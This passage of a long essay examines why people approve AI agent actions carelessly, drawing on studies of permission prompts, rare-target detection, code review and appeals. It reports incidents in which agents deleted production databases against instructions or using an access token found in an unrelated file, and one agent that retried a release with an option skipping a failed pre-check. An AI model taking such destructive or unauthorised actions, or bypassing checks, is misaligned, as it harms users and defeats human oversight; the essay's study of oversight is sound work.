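For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last saved version and destroys any work done since. The command looks the same whether or not there is new work to lose. Anthropic now gives its automated check the state of the project before such commands run. The check also looks up whether an upload's destination is public or private, because the same command can share code with a colleague or publish it to the world.

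*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a similar case. An agent tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's entire home directory, because an unescaped `~` stands for that directory. A developer might have noticed the deletion without realizing how much it would remove.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment shows how much the display matters. They kept the stakes the same throughout and tested two screens besides the conventional prompt and the full log discussed earlier, again with 20 volunteers each.

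| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last screen combined the relevant steps into a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". Reviewers then had to compare it with the user's instructions themselves. They approved unsafe requests less than half as often as they did with the short description, although the requests were no more serious.

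Arranging the facts has a less certain benefit than supplying them. After adjustment, participants approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the last screen, which arranged the facts, than with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each screen.

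Better screens take longer to read. At $100 an hour, the extra 17 seconds between the first screen and the last cost about $0.47, and the detection rate rises from 45% to about 76%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the extra reading is worth its cost only when the possible loss exceeds roughly $1,500, and counting the additional refusals of legitimate requests would raise that threshold. The extra reading makes sense for risky requests, but a person or a system has to identify them first.

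A developer who cannot tell which requests are riskier may sensibly check none. Suppose one request in a hundred could cause a $10,000 loss, the other 99 could each cause a $100 loss, and all of them look alike. The average possible loss is $199, so with the earlier figures a check saves about $0.16 on average and costs $0.50. The developer should therefore skip every check, even though checking a $10,000 request would save $8 on average.

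A glance can solve this problem if it reliably separates the two kinds of request. Say a glance takes two seconds, costs about $0.05, and always lets the developer identify the one serious request in a hundred. Glancing at every request and fully checking only the serious one costs about $0.055 per request and saves $0.08. If the developer spots only half of the serious requests, the saving falls to $0.04, which is less than the cost.

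The same developer may both economise on attention and become habituated to prompts. Economising works only if a glance is enough to spot a risky request, and habituation makes developers pay less attention to repeated prompts that look familiar. A developer who intends to read every dangerous command can still approve one by mistaking it for another test run.

People refuse intrusive requests more often when the prompt states the consequence, so Premise 2 is too strong if it means that stakes make no difference. It is more plausible for requests that look routine, where the developer has no sign that the stakes have risen.

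### Settings where every request is serious

If developers' only problem is that they can't tell which requests are risky, they should review requests better in settings where they know beforehand that mistakes have serious consequences. The higher stakes would justify checking every request, so they would not need to pick out the risky ones.

Survey evidence that developers look harder at riskier requests is weak. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, only 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful with requests at work than on personal projects. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did.

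Developers who knew about the risks were no more careful either. Among respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often people used agents and how long they had used them. Developers who gave agents more freedom also did not appear to compensate with other safeguards.

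This fits poorly with the economising account but doesn't refute it, because the survey did not measure what was at stake in each approval. The commands used to build a dangerous system need not be dangerous themselves. Someone who writes software for an infusion pump may approve commands on a test machine with little scrutiny because the code still has to pass many checks before it reaches a patient.

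The survey also relies on self-reports. People who know about more incidents may be more candid about their own habits, and Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the knowledge came before or after the careless approvals. They discarded about two-thirds of the submissions, many because respondents had finished implausibly fast, so some poor answers may remain.

The survey also suggests that personal habit matters more than the kind of work. Respondents rated how much independence they give an agent in 11 activities, from documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Some of the remaining 70% could come from individuals adjusting to risk differently, but developers showed no strong shared tendency to give agents less independence in security work than in documentation. An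 employer who wants careful approvals in a sensitive project may therefore gain more by choosing a careful developer than by telling everyone that the project is sensitive.

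## Whether higher stakes make reviewers catch more errors

Premise 4 is that higher stakes do not make reviewers careful enough to help. A natural objection to reasoning from coding prompts is that people pay attention when the stakes are high. A developer may approve test commands all day without reading them, but we would hope that a radiologist looking for cancer is more careful.

"Stakes" can mean what reviewers themselves may gain or lose, such as a bonus or a job, or what other people may lose, such as their health or income. It can also mean how much reviewers believe depends on the item in front of them, and that belief can be wrong. Stakes can be high in one of these senses and low in another. A benefits officer on a fixed salary who wrongly stops a family's payments may lose nothing and may have no idea that the file contains a mistake, even though the family can no longer pay its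 rent.

The evidence on how payment affects accuracy comes mostly from laboratories, where researchers can easily change what people earn for a right answer. Researchers can't put patients at risk to see whether doctors concentrate harder, so the evidence on harm to others comes from watching professionals at work.

### Paying people to be right

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested very large payments on 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions of another type with a bonus for a correct answer. Depending on the session, the bonus was either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), which is normal for such experiments, or 13,000 shillings. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

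People are known to get these questions wrong in predictable ways. In the Cognitive Reflection Test, for example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. In one base-rate question, students estimated how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer if 1% of women have it and the test flags 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. The answer is about 8%, and most people guess far too high. In the card task, students chose which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule was broken. The base-rate and card questions each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one.

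| Task | Correct, normal bonus | Correct, very large bonus | Average time, normal bonus | Average time, very large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | 48% | 157 s | 213 s |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | 8% | 303 s | 445 s |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | 33% | 369 s | 560 s |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | 14% | 175 s | 227 s |
| Cards, intuitive | 59% | 62% | 106 s | 135 s |

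Multiplying the bonus by 100 made students spend about 40% longer on each question, but only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. In a sixth task, an arbitrary number pulled students' estimates towards it as strongly with the large bonus as with the small one. The data rule out improvements of more than three or four percentage points on the two abstract tasks, but are consistent with improvements of up to 14 to 18 points on the intuitive versions.

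These results surprised specialists. Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, to predict them. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by about a quarter with the normal bonus and by another quarter with the very large one.

Students in the experiment who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to answer it correctly, which supports the claim that more effort doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Most of them seem to have lacked the right method, and more time with the wrong method doesn't help much. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't know what a command does may spend a minute on it and still approve it. But reviewers at work can often look the command up or ask a colleague, which the students presumably could not, so extra effort may help reviewers more.

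The students also differed from a developer who clicks "yes" by reflex. They were already spending minutes on each question before anyone offered them a month's income, so there was little carelessness for the money to reduce. Rubber-stamping looks more like the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the wrong answer comes to mind at once and a short check exposes it. That is the task where the large bonus helped, although about half of the answers were still wrong.

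None of the students was reviewing a machine's output. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a closer case, in which 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Half of the workers were told that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, but this made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

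This is weak evidence about high stakes, because a worker with an average chance of winning could expect to gain 7.5 pence on top of a £1.95 fee. The errors that workers missed are more informative. They caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had apparently garbled a number, and about 77% of those in which it had taken a number from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that couldn't be recognised without understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Workers spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). Much as in Nairobi, catching the hardest errors required understanding, which a bonus does not provide.

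### Rare errors

Payment experiments mostly use tasks where mistakes are common. Beck and colleagues scored their workers on seven suggestions, four of which were wrong. In many real reviews errors are rare, and psychologists have found that this alone makes people miss a larger share of them.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for objects in artificial baggage images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It may get worse when targets are even rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which analyses millions of trials from a mobile phone game about airport screening, reports that players were very poor at finding the rarest items.

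There are two main explanations for why people miss more targets when targets are rare, and both may be true. People may stop looking sooner because they expect to find nothing, and they may want stronger evidence before they call something a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. People became much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The size of the effect is probably exaggerated, because effects were larger in small studies than in big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results.

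Demanding stronger evidence for something rare is often sensible. The expected-loss rule for deciding whether to check a request has a counterpart for deciding whether to refuse it. A reviewer who wants to minimise losses should refuse an item when the evidence is more than this many times likelier to appear with a harmful item than with a harmless one:

(1 − base rate) / base rate × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

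If half of all items are harmful and both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1, so the reviewer should refuse whenever the evidence points even slightly towards harm. If only one item in a thousand is harmful, the threshold rises to 999. Higher stakes can lower it, but a miss would have to be 999 times as bad as a false alarm to bring it back to 1.

Higher stakes may not make a reviewer readier to refuse, because the threshold in the formula depends on the ratio between the harm of a wrong approval and the harm of a wrong refusal. In serious decisions, both are often large. Missing a cancer can be fatal, but recalling a healthy woman can lead to an unnecessary biopsy and months of anxiety. A caseworker who wrongly stops a benefit may do more harm than one who wrongly lets it through. If both harms double, the threshold stays the same, so the reviewer has a reason to look more carefully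 but not to refuse more often on the same evidence.

### Radiologists and baggage screeners

The low-prevalence effect would matter less if professionals overcame it when lives were at risk. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted. Cancers remained rare, rising from about 0.3% to 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 planted cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases were cancers.

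The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were generally visible to an expert who expected them.

The radiologists missed more than twice as many cancers in the clinic, where they believed they were deciding about real patients, as in the laboratory, where they knew that nothing depended on their answers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that professionals catch errors because other people would suffer from them.

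The stakes may still have helped the radiologists, who might have missed more than 30% of equally rare cancers if no patients had been involved. The clinic also had its usual workload and interruptions, while people in a laboratory know that someone will score them. Evans and colleagues could not remove these differences, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer.

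The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, besides requiring stronger evidence before reporting a cancer. False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic. If the radiologists had only become less willing to report cancers, and could still tell them from healthy tissue equally well, the usual statistical model predicts that misses would have risen from 12% to about 17%. Misses rose to 30%, though with only 50 cancers some of the gap could be chance.

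Professional baggage screeners also found more banned objects when these were frequent, in a test described in Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The improvement lasted when the objects became rare again. Caruso and colleagues combined multiple studies and found that rarity did not affect radiologists and security officers significantly more or less than novices.

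If permission prompts work the same way, the detection rates of 45% and about 60% in the two experiments with simulated agents probably overstate how often reviewers would catch harmful requests in real use, where such requests are much rarer. However, looking for a tumour in an image is different from judging a command or a benefits claim. Caruso and colleagues describe related experiments in which people classify things one at a time. In some of these, rarity had the opposite effect, and people who got no feedback began to count borderline items as targets when clear targets became scarce. A reviewer looking for suspicious claims could likewise become more suspicious as real fraud declined.

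Feedback seems to make a large difference. The low-prevalence effect was stronger in studies that told people after each item whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of this feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Developers using coding agents get similar feedback when they approve a command, it runs, and nothing bad happens. A radiologist may learn about a missed cancer a year later or never. In this respect, it may be harder to stay attentive when coding than in some high-stakes work, although the clinical results show that experts can miss many rare cancers even without immediate feedback.

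### What reduces the misses

Researchers have tried to weaken the low-prevalence effect with money, appeals to conscience, and changes to the task. The results for money conflict. According to *Homo economicus in visual search* (2009), people who earn rewards for finding targets and pay penalties for missing them nearly maximise their expected earnings, which implies that a large enough reward can make up for rarity. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, note that other studies contradict this. In their own experiments, people searched for several targets under a time limit, and finding the rarer ones earned more points towards a £25 lottery. The extra reward reduced misses, but rarity still had a stronger influence than reward, though the lottery was a much smaller incentive than those in a medical career.

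Telling people why the task matters can also help. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) had people with no medical training search 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. Before starting, half of one group read a neutral text about screening. The other half read a more emotional text, which described the dangers of a wrong diagnosis and told them their work might help save lives. Those who read the emotional text missed fewer cancers, with no detectable rise in false alarms. They also took longer to decide that an image was clear.

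This result is the best evidence here for the objection that people are more careful when it matters, since the payment and the images were the same and only how important participants thought the task was changed. But it comes from 40 people, and radiologists presumably already know that missing a cancer is dangerous. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped people search for a letter T among Ls but had no effect on the mammogram task, perhaps because people already took that task seriously.

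Kunar and colleagues falsely told participants that they were missing around 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. The participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. The warning mostly made them more willing to say "cancer". A frightening message on every coding agent prompt might likewise lead people to refuse more commands, both dangerous and safe, until they learned to ignore the message.

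Some of the misses may be slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often knew they had seen a target but had already pressed the wrong key, and that many misses disappeared when they could correct their last answer. But in harder searches, people still missed rare targets even when they had to slow down and could correct mistakes.

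Making targets seem less rare has worked more reliably. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed extra targets into a search and told people afterwards whether they had found them. People then also found more of the real targets. The benefit depended on how closely the extra targets resembled the real ones, and practice with Ts did little to help people find Os. Many countries require something similar in airports, where software adds images of fake weapons to the scans of real bags and notifies screeners when they have spotted one.

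A company could plant fake dangerous commands among the prompts its developers review in the same way. Developers would then expect to find dangerous commands more often, though the stakes would be the same. If the experimental results also apply to developers, they would get better at catching commands like the planted ones, but this might not help them much with kinds of danger nobody had thought to plant.

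### Experts who receive wrong advice

Radiologists in the screening experiment had to find cancers themselves, but in many high-stakes deployments an AI system gives its opinion first and the reviewer has to notice when it is wrong. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied this with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on the screen.

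The experts did better overall with the AI's help, but they replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. An older review found similar rates, 6% to 11%, in other areas of medicine. A separate analysis of medical studies, which Rosbach and colleagues also cite, found that wrong advice from software increased the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

Each expert had already judged the image correctly without help, so difficulty alone can't explain the later mistake, as it could in a simple count of errors. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had been confident when working alone. Experts who felt confident when working with the AI relied on it more.

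The experts had limited time for half of the images. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct answers more often, but when they did abandon one under time pressure, their new answer was further from the truth. Giving experts more time may therefore make these errors smaller without making them rarer. However, no patient's treatment depended on this online experiment, and pathologists might defend their own judgement more firmly when making a real diagnosis.

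Similar problems occur in cancer screening. Kunar and colleagues note that software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms helps people find rare cancers when it is accurate, but makes them miss more cancers when it is wrong. A reliable system may therefore benefit a hospital overall and still leave reviewers poor at catching its remaining mistakes.

### Serious decisions made in bulk

Many decisions with serious consequences, such as those about screening mammograms, benefit claims and fraud alerts, arrive in long queues, and one person may handle hundreds. People who find it absurd to compare a coding prompt with a medical decision are often thinking of something more like a hospital committee deciding whether one patient should have a risky operation. Its members have hours and the full file, and can discuss the case with each other.

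Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who could see the full log, typically needed 39 seconds to judge one request from an agent. In an eight-hour day without breaks, a reviewer has 96 seconds for each of 300 cases, but only 24 seconds for each of 1,200. At the volunteers' speed, 1,200 cases would take 13 hours, so the reviewer has to skip something, however much each case matters.

High stakes do little to help reviewers catch errors when every case is serious, because reviewers have limited attention. A developer can spend less time on `npm test` and more on a deletion, but a benefits officer whose files all concern somebody's income can give one family more time only by giving another less. Doubling the stakes of every case wouldn't help the officer divide that time better, unless something in the files showed which ones were likely to be wrong.

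Permission prompts are more like these queues than like the committee because they are frequent, look alike, and are mostly harmless. But reviewing is the benefits officer's job, while a permission prompt interrupts a developer's other work. The officer may also be trained to recognize bad decisions. Both differences should make the officer more careful than the developer, so coding is better evidence of the direction of the problem in bulk work than of its size.

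We can learn very little about rare, deliberated decisions from approvals of single commands. The nearest equivalent in coding is probably the agent's plan for a whole task, but users seem to read plans because plans are often wrong, and a committee may not have that incentive. If the committee's software makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases and the committee reviews 12 cases a year, it will see such a mistake about once every eight years. Errors can be as rare for this committee as for someone with a queue of hundreds, even though its members are never in a hurry.

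Such rarity may or may not dull attention in the same way. In the laboratory, people usually see hundreds of images in a row, and boredom may be part of the reason their attention fades. A committee that discusses each case from the beginning may keep finding mistakes as long as its members form their own view before they see the software's recommendation. If they come to rely on the software to prepare the case, they will have less to compare that recommendation with.

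The type of decision can also change while the stakes stay the same. Software that prepares each case in advance lets a manager give one officer 1,200 files a day instead of 300, and it may be bought to save on staff. The officer then has 24 seconds to read each file, though the decision still determines whether a family can pay its rent.

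## Whether reversibility explains careless approval

Developers may approve permission prompts carelessly because a prompt is rarely the last chance to catch an error. Version control keeps earlier versions of their files, automated tests run the new code, and a colleague often reads a change before it joins the shared project. Similarly, a benefits officer with 24 seconds for each file will miss mistakes, but a family that loses its benefit can appeal. If this explanation is right, careless approval should be rarer where no later check exists.

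### What makes an action reversible

How reversible an action is depends on how completely its effects can be undone, how long that takes and what it costs. A developer who overwrites a file can often restore the old version exactly, in seconds and at no cost. A company that emails the wrong price to its customers can send a correction within minutes, but some customers may already have acted on the first email.

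Reversibility is different from stakes, which concern how much harm a mistake does in the first place.

| | Possible to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | An agent overwrites a scratch file that has a saved copy | An agent deletes an afternoon's unsaved work |
| High stakes | An agency wrongly stops a family's benefit | A lethal strike hits the wrong person |

The developer can rewrite the lost code, but it will take another afternoon. If the agency pays the family everything it is owed after six months, and the family has lost its home in the meantime, the payment doesn't fully undo the harm.

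### How much a later check is worth

In the earlier example, reading a request paid for itself only if a harmful one would do more than $625 of damage. A later check lowers the damage to expect:

expected damage = later detection rate × cost of repair + (1 − later detection rate) × full loss

Suppose a bad edit would cost $5,000 if it reached customers and $50 if a colleague caught it first. If colleagues catch 90% of bad edits, a bad edit costs $545 on average, and the developer can reasonably skip reading the prompt. If they catch only half, the average is $2,525, and the developer should read the prompt.

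Anthropic applies similar reasoning in auto mode. The second model doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. This is a sensible design, but it doesn't show that people treat reversible actions differently when they click "yes". A developer who does treat them differently still has to know which actions are reversible and how good the later checks are.

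### Damage that was hard to undo

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes a case in which he was wrong about both. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform relies on a record of what already exists, and Grigorev had left that record on his old computer, so the agent began to build everything again.

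Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to remove only the duplicates. He then copied the old record across, but did not notice the agent load it. When the agent announced that it would use `terraform destroy`, he let it run because this seemed logical. With the old record loaded, the command also covered a live course platform and deleted a database holding two and a half years of students' work.

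Grigorev had counted on automatic backups, but the command deleted those too. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later. He now reads every Terraform plan himself and runs destructive commands by hand.

Grigorev had caught the first sign of trouble and thought about the command before letting it run, so this was not quite rubber-stamping. His later change of habit fits the idea that people take more care once they know an action may be permanent. But he learned this only after the deletion, and he had been relaxed partly because he believed backups would save him.

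In other cases the user had no chance to refuse. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and the user, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent working in a test environment tried to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Nobody had asked for the deletion, and it required no confirmation. Nine seconds later the company's live data and its backups were gone, and the next morning rental firms had no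 record of the bookings for customers arriving at the counter.

Railway, the company's cloud provider, recovered the data a few days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). As Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog, a person who deleted the same volume through the website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent had used the API, where deletion took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. Whether the deletion could be undone depended on how it was made, and a user who knew only the website would have underestimated the risk.

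These cases became news because they were dramatic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives a broader picture, covering 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks and 83 describe weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Among the incidents and attacks where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they fixed in a minute, so the share of permanent losses among all agent errors is probably much lower.

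The researchers judged that how users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to run actions without asking. This counts against the objection, because a user who turns off every prompt gives up the chance to stop irreversible actions as well as reversible ones. Developers say they check deletions more carefully, but they can't if the agent no longer asks. However, these users may have assumed that version control would protect them, and the reports leave out the users it did protect.

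Version control protects less than many people expect. Git, the most common system, covers only the files the user has told it to track, and developers often exclude large files and files with passwords. In the reports, 42% of the harm reached outside the project. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete along with everything else. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who had told an agent to leave the original files alone and work on copies. While cleaning up, the agent followed links from the copies back to the originals and deleted about 48,000 of them, along with the history needed to restore them. The story's only source is a Reddit post that has since been deleted, but the mechanism is plausible.

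Repair also can't begin until somebody notices the damage. In the reports that made clear whether and when users noticed, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Most cases in the last group were demonstrations by security researchers that an agent could leak secrets silently.

### Whether anyone reads the code later

When developers approve an edit carelessly, the later checks they are most likely to have in mind are tests and code review. Code review records show what happens next. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with an AI agent to those people wrote alone, in the same open-source projects over the same period. They counted how many went through without a comment or review from anyone but the author and automated tools.

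The share was 79% for merged pull requests written with AI and 19.8% for those written without it. The gap remains among contributors of similar standing, so differences in who uses AI are unlikely to be the whole reason for it. In the table, "established" contributors are the half who wrote the most of the existing code, and "new" contributors had written none of it.

| Merged pull requests | No outside comment or review | Average comments | Average time to merge |
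|---|---|---|---|
| Established contributors, with AI | 61% | 0.68 | 1.0 days |
| Established contributors, without AI | 15% | 2.58 | 2.3 days |
| New contributors, with AI | 87% | 0.18 | 0.2 days |
| New contributors, without AI | 23% | 2.99 | 3.7 days |

Projects normally review newcomers' code most closely, but here newcomers who used AI got the least attention. Still, a maintainer can read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without comment, so silence doesn't prove carelessness. Gao and colleagues also did not compare the kinds of task, and they suspect that people use AI for the easy ones.

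*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) gives that suspicion some support. The study compared agent-written pull requests with human-written ones selected to resemble them, and most of the gap disappeared. In projects with both kinds, its counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent-written requests and 31% of the human-written ones. The two studies count reviews differently, so this doesn't settle the matter, but small routine changes may get little human review whoever writes them.

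The kind of human involvement did differ, with people reviewing without AI help in 25% of reviewed human-written requests but only 8% of reviewed agent-written ones. About a quarter of human comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test. Even among the comments that Duma and colleagues classed as human review, some consist only of "looks good to me".

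Other evidence suggests that reviewers work harder on AI code. Gao and colleagues found that projects merged only 55% of the pull requests submitted by the agent's own account, and that fewer than 2% of those merged had no human feedback. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. People may have used some of those rounds to steer the agent.

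Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Respondents were willing to review AI-written changes if these were limited in scope, came with evidence beyond the automated tests, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Reviewers thus expect the author to have checked the code already. If the author approves edits unread because a reviewer will look later, nobody reads the code, even though each may be acting reasonably in relying on the other.

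An agent can also bypass a later check. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an agent tried to release new software, failed an automated pre-check, and tried again with an option that skipped it. A developer who approved the second command without reading it would have let the agent skip the check that made careless approval seem safe.

### Extra sign-off at Amazon

Companies can respond to weak later checks by adding more checks. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The report followed several outages of Amazon's retail website, including one that prevented shoppers from checking out for six hours.

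Amazon says that the reports of new approval requirements are false and that only one of the outages involved an AI tool. In that case, it says, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that CNBC obtained documents promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day programme that required two reviews before changes to 335 critical systems. If that is right, the extra review depended on how critical the system was, regardless of whether AI was involved.

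Amazon does confirm a related measure, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which it introduced after a smaller outage in December 2025. The outage affected a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem "without intervention", The Stack reports. Amazon required the reviews even though it blames misconfigured access permissions, which it says could have caused the same trouble with any tool.

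A second sign-off helps only if the second person has time to review the change. If eight junior engineers each submit five AI-assisted changes a day, a senior engineer who spends 12 minutes on each will spend eight hours a day reviewing. The senior engineer could then start clicking through sign-offs the way users click through agent prompts.

### Appeals against decisions about people

Many reviewers in high-stakes work do have something to fall back on, contrary to the objection's assumption. An insurance reviewer or a benefits officer knows that the person affected can appeal, and may therefore approve a computer's recommendation more readily, just as a developer relies on code review.

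Appeals catch few errors if few people use them. KFF, a health policy research organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans choose instead of the public one. When insurers denied requests for advance approval in 2023, patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the denials. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. The figures cover all such denials, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

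Out of 1,000 denials, that makes 117 appeals and about 96 reversals. The other 883 denials stood without an appeal. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that insurers would have reversed 82% of those 883. But if only a fifth of them deserved reversal, about 177 people went without care they should have had, nearly twice as many as won on appeal. A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer was careless, because an appeal may include medical records that the reviewer never saw.

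Unlike a test suite, which runs on every change without anyone having to ask, an appeal happens only if the person affected understands the decision, knows they can appeal and has the energy to do so. People who need medical care or have just lost their income often find this difficult. Even a full reversal may not repair the harm. A patient whose treatment is approved after two months may have become sicker, and back payments don't return a flat to an evicted family.

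Appeals also do not correct mistakes in the other direction, since nobody appeals against a benefit they should not have received. A person killed by a strike cannot appeal at all. If reversibility were the main reason for careless approval, we would expect reviewers to be most careful in cases like the strike. But they would still face the time pressure Santoro describes, and knowing that the decision is final would not give them better information.

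### How reversible decisions become hard to reverse

Even when each decision is easy to undo, a long series of them may not be. A developer can usually remove yesterday's change with one command. A year later, hundreds of other changes may depend on it, and removing it would break them. If nobody read the code when it was added, the developers may not know what would break.

The same can happen in an office. Suppose a benefits agency has 100 officers who each decide 300 cases a day, and it buys software that lets each of them decide 1,200. The agency now needs only 25 officers. In the first month, it could simply switch the software off. Once it has let 75 people go, it would have to hire and train replacements first, and after some years the remaining officers may never have prepared a case without the software. All their decisions could still be open to appeal even though the agency could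 no longer operate without the software that recommends them.

This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear for whole societies, and it can happen without anyone approving a harmful request. An officer might carefully examine each recommendation and find it correct, and the agency would still come to depend on the software. Even good checks on individual decisions are not designed to detect that dependence.

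## Whether liability and professional norms keep reviewers attentive

Doctors, pilots, lawyers and officials are accountable for their decisions in ways that most developers are not. A doctor who signs a harmful prescription may be sued or lose their licence, and doctors are trained for years to check what they sign. Many people would therefore expect these professionals to read an AI system's advice more carefully than developers read permission prompts.

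That expectation combines several pressures. Legal liability is the threat that a court or licensing body will punish a reviewer after something goes wrong. Accountability means having to explain a decision to a superior or peer, even if it did no harm. Professionals may also believe in the norm themselves, as when a nurse double-checks a dose on a quiet night shift because they think a good nurse does that. A reviewer can face one of these pressures without the others. For example, judges are very hard to sue but usually care about getting the law right, and a contractor may be fully liable for work that nobody ever looks at.

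### Accountability in the flight simulator

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used simulated flights to study accountability and automation. Skitka describes the basic experiment in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge moved into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the map and gauges never did.

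Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

| Average per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid stayed silent | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | – | 3.92 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

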